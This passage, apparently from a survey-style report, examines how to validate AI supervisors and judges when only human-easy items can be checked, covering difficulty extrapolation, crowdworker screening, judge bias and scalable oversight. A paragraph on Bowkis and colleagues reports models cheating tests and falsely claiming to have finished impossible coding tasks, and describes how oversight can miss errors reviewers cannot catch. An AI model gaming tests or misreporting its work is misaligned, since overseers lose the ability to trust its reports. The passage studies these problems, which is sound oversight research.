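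A second experiment, on programming problems, gives a rough measure of evaluator accuracy by difficulty level. The researchers trained solvers and evaluators on introductory problems only. For each test problem, the solver wrote 16 programs and the evaluator chose one. The evaluator can succeed only if at least one of the 16 is correct, so the fairest measure is how often it chooses a correct program when there is one. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published results for the 34-billion-parameter models.

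| | Introductory (100 problems) | Interview (300) | Competition (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one program correct | 44.0% | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Evaluator's choice correct | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| Evaluator's success when a correct program exists | 68% | 58% | 38% |
| Success of a random choice on the same problems | 43% | 29% | 25% |

The evaluator succeeded less often as the problems got harder, but so did random choice, because fewer of the 16 programs were correct. At the interview level, which the evaluator had never trained on, it beat random choice by slightly more than at the introductory level. The competition result is based on three successes out of eight. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the evaluator's success rate was about half at every level. These results support the claim that an evaluator trained on easy problems is useful on moderately harder ones, but they provide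 little evidence about very hard ones.

### Easy examples for solvers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied only solvers. They compared a model's accuracy on hard test questions in three conditions: with no training, with easy training questions and with hard ones. "Training" here includes putting about ten solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model itself. Their main measure is

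gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples - accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples - accuracy with none)

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt. The MMLU results cover only its science and mathematics questions, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts.

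| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | school grade | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | cognitive skill | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU | high school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| GSM8K | reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
| StrategyQA | reasoning steps | 72% | -21% to 165% |

Hase and colleagues summarise this as 70% to 100% of the gap and call the results statistically significant. But only the ARC results for school grade and cognitive skill are precise, and the StrategyQA interval includes zero. When they tested on questions of all difficulties, they had more data, and the estimates were higher (87% to 100%) and the intervals narrower.

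Easy examples can close a large share of the gap even when the model does poorly on hard questions. With examples of mixed difficulty, Llama-2-70b got about 56% of all GSM8K questions right. It got less than 30% of the hard questions right, whether the examples were easy, medium or hard. The 79% in the table means that easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones, not that the model solved 79% of the hard questions or did as well on them as on easy ones.

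The researchers' explanation is that a few examples bring out knowledge the model already has, since ten school questions can't teach college physics. To check whether the examples merely showed the model the format of the task, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Results still depended on which examples the model saw, so format alone could not explain them. If the explanation is right, easy examples of good judging could help a supervisor but wouldn't supply expertise it lacks.

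The benefit may shrink as the difference in difficulty between training and test items grows. On college questions, training on high-school examples recovered about 97% of the gap, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. The school examples came from ARC and the test questions from MMLU, so the change of benchmark may explain some of the drop. Hase and colleagues point out that all their test questions had reliable answers, so the results may not extend to questions that people can rarely settle even with great effort.

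Labels for easy training items are usually cheaper and more accurate. In one test on MMLU, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This supports training a supervisor on easy items but doesn't justify testing it only on them.

### Training on one difficulty level at a time

The training experiments of Kordi, Nayak and colleagues suggest the opposite. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a model on one of their ten groups of items, sorted by difficulty for models, and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every group with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and measured how much the fine-tuning changed each model's accuracy.

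Accuracy improved mostly on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest group helped with other easy groups, but the benefit faded quickly and was gone in the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest group made models worse at easy questions. When the training and test groups differed enough in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model, whether the training questions were the easier or the harder ones. Training had almost no effect on ARC. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately well, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

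Some of the losses may have little to do with difficulty. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a model simply because the training text differs from the way it normally answers. The groups were also small, with about 76 questions each for MuSR. The researchers left two other benchmarks out of the main results because models showed no clear sign of learning from groups of fewer than 55 questions.

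The paper also infers from these results that good performance on hard problems doesn't imply good performance on easy ones. But the experiment shows only that training on hard questions may not improve a model's answers to easy ones. Testing the inference requires comparing a model's scores on hard and easy questions, and the untrained Qwen3 models in the same paper scored higher on every easier group. This is expected because the groups were sorted by how difficult the questions are for models, but it is the opposite of what the inference suggests.

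Ding, Deng and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *Easy2Hard-Bench*. They divided the training problems into seven groups by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for competition mathematics and GSM8K. For the chess puzzles, they used a small GPT-2 model already trained on records of chess games. They compared each model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen problems, rather than with an untrained model.

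Training again helped most on problems of similar difficulty. For the chess model, the benefit extended to problems further from the training difficulty. In mathematics, training on the harder problems generalized much worse than training on a random mixture. However, each dataset had only one mixed-difficulty model as a baseline, so an unusually good or bad run could shift all the comparisons.

### Where the disagreement comes from

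Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to human difficulty labels, which can make training on easy items look better than it is. If the labels are unrelated to difficulty for models, the "easy" and "hard" training sets are equally hard for them. Training on either set should then work equally well, and the gap recovered should be about 100% even without real generalization from easy to hard. This probably explains part of the ARC result, because human ratings of ARC questions correlate only weakly with model difficulty. With examples in the prompt, accuracy on hard ARC questions differed by at most 0.2 percentage points depending on whether the examples were easy, medium or hard.

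But the source of the labels can't be the whole explanation, as the table shows.

| Study | Source of difficulty labels | Trained models | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | people | evaluators and solvers | voting without an evaluator | evaluators help on hard problems |
| Hase and colleagues | people and models | solvers | no examples | easy examples nearly as good as hard ones |
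| Ding and colleagues | people or models, by dataset | solvers | training on mixed difficulty | best at similar difficulty |
| Kordi and colleagues | models | solvers | no fine-tuning | gains mainly at similar difficulty |

Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how hard smaller models found them, and training on easy examples still worked well. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found that training worked best on items similar in difficulty to the test items in competition mathematics and chess, where difficulty labels are based on how people performed. In the experiment with evaluators, the human labels clearly matched difficulty for models, since solvers did two to three times as well on the easy problems as on the hard ones.

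The training method and the baseline probably matter more. Hase and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. With no examples, it solved only 4.8% of GSM8K problems, so examples could bring out a lot of existing ability. The models that Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned had already had this training, so fine-tuning had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. Dividing questions into ten groups also allows wider differences in difficulty than using only easy, medium and hard.

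Kordi and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Sun and colleagues, but they didn't train any evaluators. The two sets of results are compatible, because training on easy problems could fail to improve a solver on hard problems and still improve an evaluator on them. None of the experiments trained evaluators on items grouped by how hard they are for models, which would be the most direct test for AI supervisors.

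### Judge accuracy by difficulty level

The claim about prediction needs different evidence, namely a judge's accuracy at each difficulty level on items with known answers. The steep decline Cong and colleagues found in the grading of science answers can't be used as evidence here, because they sorted the answers by the graders' own errors.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports separate results for cases called "nearly agree" and "ambiguous". Accuracy fell from 98.0% on the first kind to 62.3% on the second for GLM-5.3, and from 94.4% to 70.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in its default setting, which reversed the ranking of the two models. However, the names suggest that the cases differ in how clear the right verdict is, and a difficult item can have a clear answer.

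The longest prompt raised accuracy on ambiguous cases from 61.8% to 66.3% but lowered it on the clearer "nearly agree" cases from 98.1% to 93.6%. A developer who tested only the clearer cases would reject the prompt that works better on the ambiguous ones.

A judge with access to the correct answer has a much simpler task. In *KCSAT-ML*, the dataset of South Korean exam questions, GPT-5 received the official answer and only had to decide whether a model's answer matched it. Its verdicts matched those from a fixed set of rules on 99.31% of 70,431 answers. The paper reports no tendency to accept or reject too readily, although GPT-5 was the more lenient of the two in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The rules failed to find a final answer in about a quarter of the outputs, and the judge may be less accurate on those. The paper doesn't report agreement by difficulty, but comparing two numbers shouldn't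 get much harder when the problem does. A validation set graded this way provides little evidence of how well a model judges without an answer key.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested judges without giving them the correct answers, and divided problems into four equal groups by difficulty. On harder problems, the judges recognised fewer of the correct answers, partly because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares the results. If its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers involved such a mistake. The judges' ability to spot wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

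Even if a judge rejects the same share of wrong answers at every level of difficulty, the answers it accepts are less likely to be correct on hard problems, because more of the answers to those problems are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones at every level of difficulty. If 90% of the answers to easy problems are correct, 98% of the answers it accepts are correct. If only 30% of the answers to hard problems are correct, that share drops to 67%. If the judge also accepts only 70% of the correct answers to hard problems, the share drops to 60%.

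## What a pass on human-easy items shows about an AI supervisor

Because judges can get worse as problems get harder, a developer who has tested a supervisor only on human-easy items has to estimate how well it will do on the rest. The items that matter most are the target items, which the supervisor will judge in use and which people can't check. Estimating its accuracy on them from the test requires three assumptions:

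- The supervisor is accurate on human-easy items.
- Items that are harder for people are also harder for the supervisor, by the same amount.
- The developer knows how much harder the target items are for people than the test items.

If all three are true, the Rasch formula gives the supervisor's accuracy on the target items. But the test provides evidence only about its accuracy on human-easy items.

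The words "by the same amount" are necessary. If people and the supervisor share only the order of difficulty, accuracy on easy items sets only an upper limit on accuracy on harder ones. A supervisor that gets 98% of human-easy items right could then get 97% or 5% of the target items right.

The size of the gap is also hard to establish for the items that matter most. If everyone in a group fails an item, its Rasch difficulty has no finite estimate, so people's results can't show whether it is 4 or 8 logits harder than the test items. And if nobody knows the right answer to an item, researchers can't count how many people failed it.

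Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss a similar problem with using AI agents for AI safety research. Much of this research consists of tasks that lack clear success criteria and that people judge badly. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easier to check and rely on the training to generalise to the rest, but they would then have to predict the agents' performance on those other tasks because they couldn't measure it.

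The paper, which is an argument rather than an experiment, gives two reasons to doubt such predictions. First, agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent that writes a test for hidden goals in another model might name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to that model. Second, a model may behave differently when it can't solve a task. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. If a supervisor can solve every item in a validation set, the developer is unlikely to see such behaviour.

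### How well the same method works for people

Employers of human raters rely on a similar inference. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes qualification tests, which workers must pass before starting a task. It cites a 2010 study by Heer and Bostock in which such tests screened out unprepared workers and improved the results.

The inference is safer for people because the order of difficulty is more similar between groups of people than between people and models. Suppose that difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits in each group being compared. If the correlation is 0.93, as it was between the samples of pupils that He-Yueya and colleagues compared in mathematics, items that are 4 logits harder for one group are on average 3.7 logits harder for the other, and individual items deviate from that average by about 0.7 logits. If the correlation is 0.4, about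 what Lalor, Wu and Yu found between people and neural networks, the same items are on average only 1.6 logits harder for the other group, but individual items deviate by about 1.8 logits. When the correlation is low, items that are hard for people are therefore easier for the model, on average, than people's results suggest, but the difficulty of individual items is much less predictable.

*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an easy qualification test improves accuracy on harder work. Workers labelled photographs of cattle. In the easy task, they said whether a fetal membrane was visible near a cow's hindquarters. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, which of four descriptions fitted the picture. The researchers combined three workers' answers into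 one label per image. The table shows the accuracy of these labels.

| Screening | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Amazon's "Masters" badge for workers | 94.4% | 52.8% |

The easy test raised accuracy on the hard task by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for the hard test, but the labels were still wrong for 28% of the images. Even among people, passing an easy test is better evidence of who will do well on hard items than of how accurate they will be.

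The hard test was also the better filter for the easy task. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests partly measure how carefully people work. Guessing may also matter, because a worker who guessed at random had about a 5% chance of passing the easy test, which required eight correct answers to ten yes-or-no questions, but less than a 1% chance of passing the hard one. Screening for carelessness is probably less useful with language models, whose errors on hard items usually have other causes. The screened groups had only 16 to 26 members each, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have changed the results.

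Other studies found weaker effects. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers looked for faults in software, and their qualification scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.13 with their later accuracy. If there were no ties, the worker with the higher score would also be the more accurate one in about 57% of pairs. Two groups chosen by test score would have found all the faults, but the researchers identified these groups after seeing the results. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which had workers label emotions in recorded speech, concludes that stricter pretests improve data quality only marginally.

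Employers can also mix questions with known answers into the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends a few tens to a hundred of them, with answers that are certain and questions from the same distribution as the rest of the work. These two requirements conflict for target items, because people can't check a random sample of them well enough to be certain of the answers.

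### Imprecision and bias

Suppose a supervisor judges 200 equally difficult human-easy items and gets 196 right, or 98%. Its ability is then ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 logits above the difficulty of the items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

standard error = 1 / √(number of items × accuracy × (1 - accuracy))

Easy items measure ability poorly because the estimate depends on just a few errors. If a supervisor gets 98% of 200 items right, the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.51 logits, compared with 0.14 if it gets half of them right. At 98% accuracy, a developer would need about 2,550 items to match the precision of 200 items at 50%.

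Suppose the target items are 4 logits harder for people. If they are also 4 logits harder for the supervisor, its expected accuracy on them is 1 / (1 + exp(0.11)), or 47%. The table shows how the number of easy items affects the precision of this prediction when the supervisor scores 98% on the test.

| Easy items in the test | Standard error of ability | Predicted accuracy on target items (95% interval) |
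|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.51 logits | 25% to 71% |
| 2,000 | 0.16 logits | 40% to 55% |
| 20,000 | 0.05 logits | 45% to 50% |

These intervals assume that the target items are 4 logits harder for the supervisor too. If they are only 1 logit harder for it, its accuracy on them is 95%. If they are 6 logits harder, it is 11%. After testing 20,000 easy items, the developer would be confident that the accuracy was close to 47% and could be wrong by almost 50 percentage points. Testing more human-easy items gives a better estimate of the supervisor's ability, but doesn't show how difficult the target items are for it.

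Extrapolating from human-easy items can underestimate or overestimate an AI supervisor's performance on the target items. On the large exams, models solved many items that students found hard, so the extrapolation would have been too pessimistic. It could be too optimistic for target items that depend on diagrams or resemble a famous problem with a different answer. A developer who has tested only human-easy items can't tell which error to expect.

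Training can make a supervisor's accuracy on items people can check a worse guide to its accuracy on items they can't. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a supervisor starts with a 5% error rate on both kinds of item, and training removes nine tenths of the errors that people can see. Accuracy on the validation set, which contains only checkable items, rises from 95% to 99.5%, but the error rate on the uncheckable items could still be 5%.

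### What failures and passes establish

A failure on human-easy items is informative whether or not items that are harder for people are also harder for models. If a supervisor misjudges 20 of 200 such items and the answer key is right, it will probably misjudge similar items in use. People can also examine these errors and often see what went wrong. A failure doesn't show that the supervisor will do worse on items that are hard for people, since it may come from a weakness that those items don't test.

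A pass puts a limit on the error rate for items drawn in the same way as the test items. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent items is (1 - e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. If a supervisor makes no errors on 200 items, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such items is at most about 1.5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the supervisor would have to judge 3,000 items without an error. With four errors in 200, the limit is about 4.5%.

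This limit applies only to items like those in the test. Suppose such items make up 80% of a supervisor's work and target items make up the other 20%. A perfect score on 200 test items limits the error rate on the first group to 1.5%, but without further assumptions the supervisor could get every target item wrong, so its error rate across the whole workload could be as high as about 21%. Even if item difficulties were exactly the same for the supervisor as for people, a perfect score on 200 items would guarantee only about 55% accuracy on items 4 logits harder.

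A high score can also come from accepting nearly everything. If 98% of the answers in the validation set are correct, a supervisor that approves every answer scores 98%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) therefore recommends measuring verifier gain instead, which is the expected improvement in accuracy from resampling answers until a judge accepts one.

For example, suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero. A judge that recognises 85% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones is only 85% accurate, but 98% of the answers it accepts are correct, so its gain is 8 percentage points. Models answer many human-easy items correctly, so a developer who uses their answers has to add enough wrong ones to tell these two judges apart.

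### Hard items with independently known answers

A developer can avoid much of the extrapolation from human-easy items by testing the supervisor on items that are hard for people but have answers from an independent source. Such items include mathematical proofs that a computer can check, correct solutions in which the developer has planted an error, and questions about future events, which the developer can score once the outcome is known.

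Each source has drawbacks. Writing a proof that a computer can check takes skill, and many subjects have no equivalent. Bowkis and colleagues classify proving a theorem as a "crisp" task, one whose success can be verified, but they are most concerned about tasks without clear criteria. Items with planted errors are easy to make from a solution known to be correct, because the person who plants an error knows where it is. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors models make. The test also needs unaltered solutions, because otherwise a supervisor that rejects everything would pass.

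Outcomes take time to arrive, and the developer may have replaced the supervisor by then. They also depend partly on chance. An event that a supervisor correctly judges to be 70% likely will still fail to happen three times in ten, so a developer needs many outcomes to distinguish bad luck from bad judgment.

Experts can instead label errors that models have made. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students labeled roughly 900 cases, and a second person verified each label. The work took about 90 hours, or six minutes per case. At that rate, it would take 30 hours to label the 300 cases needed to show that a supervisor's error rate is at most 1%, and the supervisor would have to judge all 300 correctly. In a separate check, experts averaged 95.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Even expert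 labels would therefore be too unreliable to confirm an error rate of 0.1%.

Items with independently known answers may also be unusually easy to judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that models verify answers to mathematical and logical problems more easily than answers to factual recall questions. A supervisor's score on difficult proofs may therefore overstate how well it would judge a difficult medical or historical claim. To justify such a test, a developer has to show that the proofs and the target items are hard for the supervisor in similar ways.

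### Items chosen by model difficulty

Alternatively, developers can run many models on items with trusted answers, fit a Rasch model and choose items close to the supervisor's ability. If the supervisor gets about half of these items right, 200 of them are enough to measure its ability to the precision calculated earlier, 0.14 logits. This method also finds items that people consider easy but most models get wrong. Cong and colleagues suggest predicting which items are like this and using the predictions to decide which ones to send to a person, a stronger judge or an additional check against the source text.

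The method requires answers from a varied pool of models, and developers have to update the difficulties as models improve. It also doesn't produce answer keys for target items. If people can't check an item and no other source has the answer, a developer can't tell whether the models got it wrong.

It is tempting to use the models' agreement as a substitute for a key, but models can share the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this happens. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for chance:

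similarity = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

If two models each get 90% of the items right and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the items and both are wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If both are right or both are wrong on 94% of the items, the similarity is 0.67. The researchers' measure refines this calculation by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities the models give to each option.

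They then had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured accuracy and similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a good judge should resemble accurate models and give them high scores. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

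In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In multiple-choice form, the small Qwen model had answered 41% of the questions correctly and the Llama model 51%. The bias extended to similar models outside the judge's own family, so choosing a model from another developer may not be enough to avoid it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that judges wrongly accept more answers when their own solutions resemble those of the model they are judging.

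The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer keys might explain some of it, because strong models can agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and its correlations don't prove that similarity biases judges.

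Shared errors matter most when developers use agreement between judges instead of an answer key. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same wrong answer only 1% of the time. If the second judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the first accepts, this rises to 6%, and a developer who relies on their agreement and assumes their mistakes are unrelated will miss six times as many errors as expected. An item that all models get wrong in the same way will also look easy, because they all give the same answer.

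If there is a trusted answer key and the supervisor tends to fail the same items as other models, those models' measured failures help predict its own. For this purpose, the pool needs to include models that resemble the supervisor. A second model that has to catch the supervisor's errors should instead be as different from it as possible.

### Screening for differential item functioning

A DIF analysis can identify validation items that are disproportionately hard for models. If a developer removed them, as exam designers do, human and model difficulties would agree better on the remaining items, but the target items would not change. It is more useful to find out what the flagged items have in common and add more like them to the validation set.

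The main drawback is the number of people needed. He-Yueya and colleagues needed at least 150 pupils to get stable difficulty estimates for their mathematics questions. With 150 people answering each item, a validation set of 200 items would require 30,000 answers.

Human-easy items are also hard to screen. If 98% of 150 people get an item right, the standard error of its difficulty for people is 0.58 logits. A developer could then easily miss a 1-logit difference between people and models, even if the item's difficulty for models were known exactly. The method also can't be used on items that nobody in the human group can answer, because it compares the two groups' success rates.

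### Experts who check what non-experts cannot

Experts can check many items that most people can't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use this fact in an experimental design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then evaluate the result.

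The same design could test the extrapolation from human-easy items. A developer would validate a supervisor on items that non-experts can check, predict its accuracy on harder ones, and then have experts check a random sample of the harder items. If the developer predicted 47% accuracy and the experts found that it was 95% or 11%, the developer would know that the items' difficulty for people didn't match their difficulty for the supervisor.

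Bowman and colleagues tested the simpler question of whether people do better on hard questions when they can chat with an unreliable model. The questions were exam questions from MMLU and reading questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question. They used existing answer keys in place of experts.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, with time limit |
|---|---|---|
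| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the participants were sometimes overconfident. On 84 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Without an answer key or an expert, they would have had no reliable way to discover this. A developer could be overconfident in the same way about a supervisor that has passed a test on easy items.

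The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per dataset in the final results. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor's users can't do for target items. They conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

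The more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who lack the software expertise to specify or check what they want from a model, and measures how close their supervision comes to that of experts. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. The evidence for these protocols therefore comes from experiments, and it is unclear how well they would work under the time pressure and volume of real use.

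Using experts costs money, and a supervisor's verdict can influence theirs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human oversight in which it was difficult to give useful help to judges who saw the output of an AI system they knew was usually right. Experts should therefore reach their own verdict before they see the supervisor's. This takes longer than confirming an existing verdict, but an expert who sees the supervisor's verdict first may repeat its mistake, and the developer would then count that mistake as a success.

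Some items are too broad for any single expert. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists to rule out wrong options instead. A cardiologist may be able to say that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the specialist for that option whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the question has one option that is known to be wrong. They estimate a model's accuracy on these questions with

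accuracy = (K - 1) × q - (K - 2)

where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 - 2 = 70%. On average, the estimate is correct, even though nobody has identified the right answers to these questions.

However, a developer needs 1 + (K - 2)/accuracy times as many labels to match the precision of full answers. At 80% accuracy, this is 3.5 times as many for questions with four options and 11 times as many for questions with ten. Specialists' mistakes also have a larger effect, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K - 1. With ten options, an error of 1 percentage point in q shifts the estimated accuracy by 9 points.

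Yin and colleagues' method could estimate the average accuracy of a supervisor that picks the best of several candidate answers, provided each candidate falls within some specialist's field. The estimate wouldn't rely on human-easy items. But the method doesn't show which of the supervisor's choices are wrong unless a specialist happens to rule out the option it chose.
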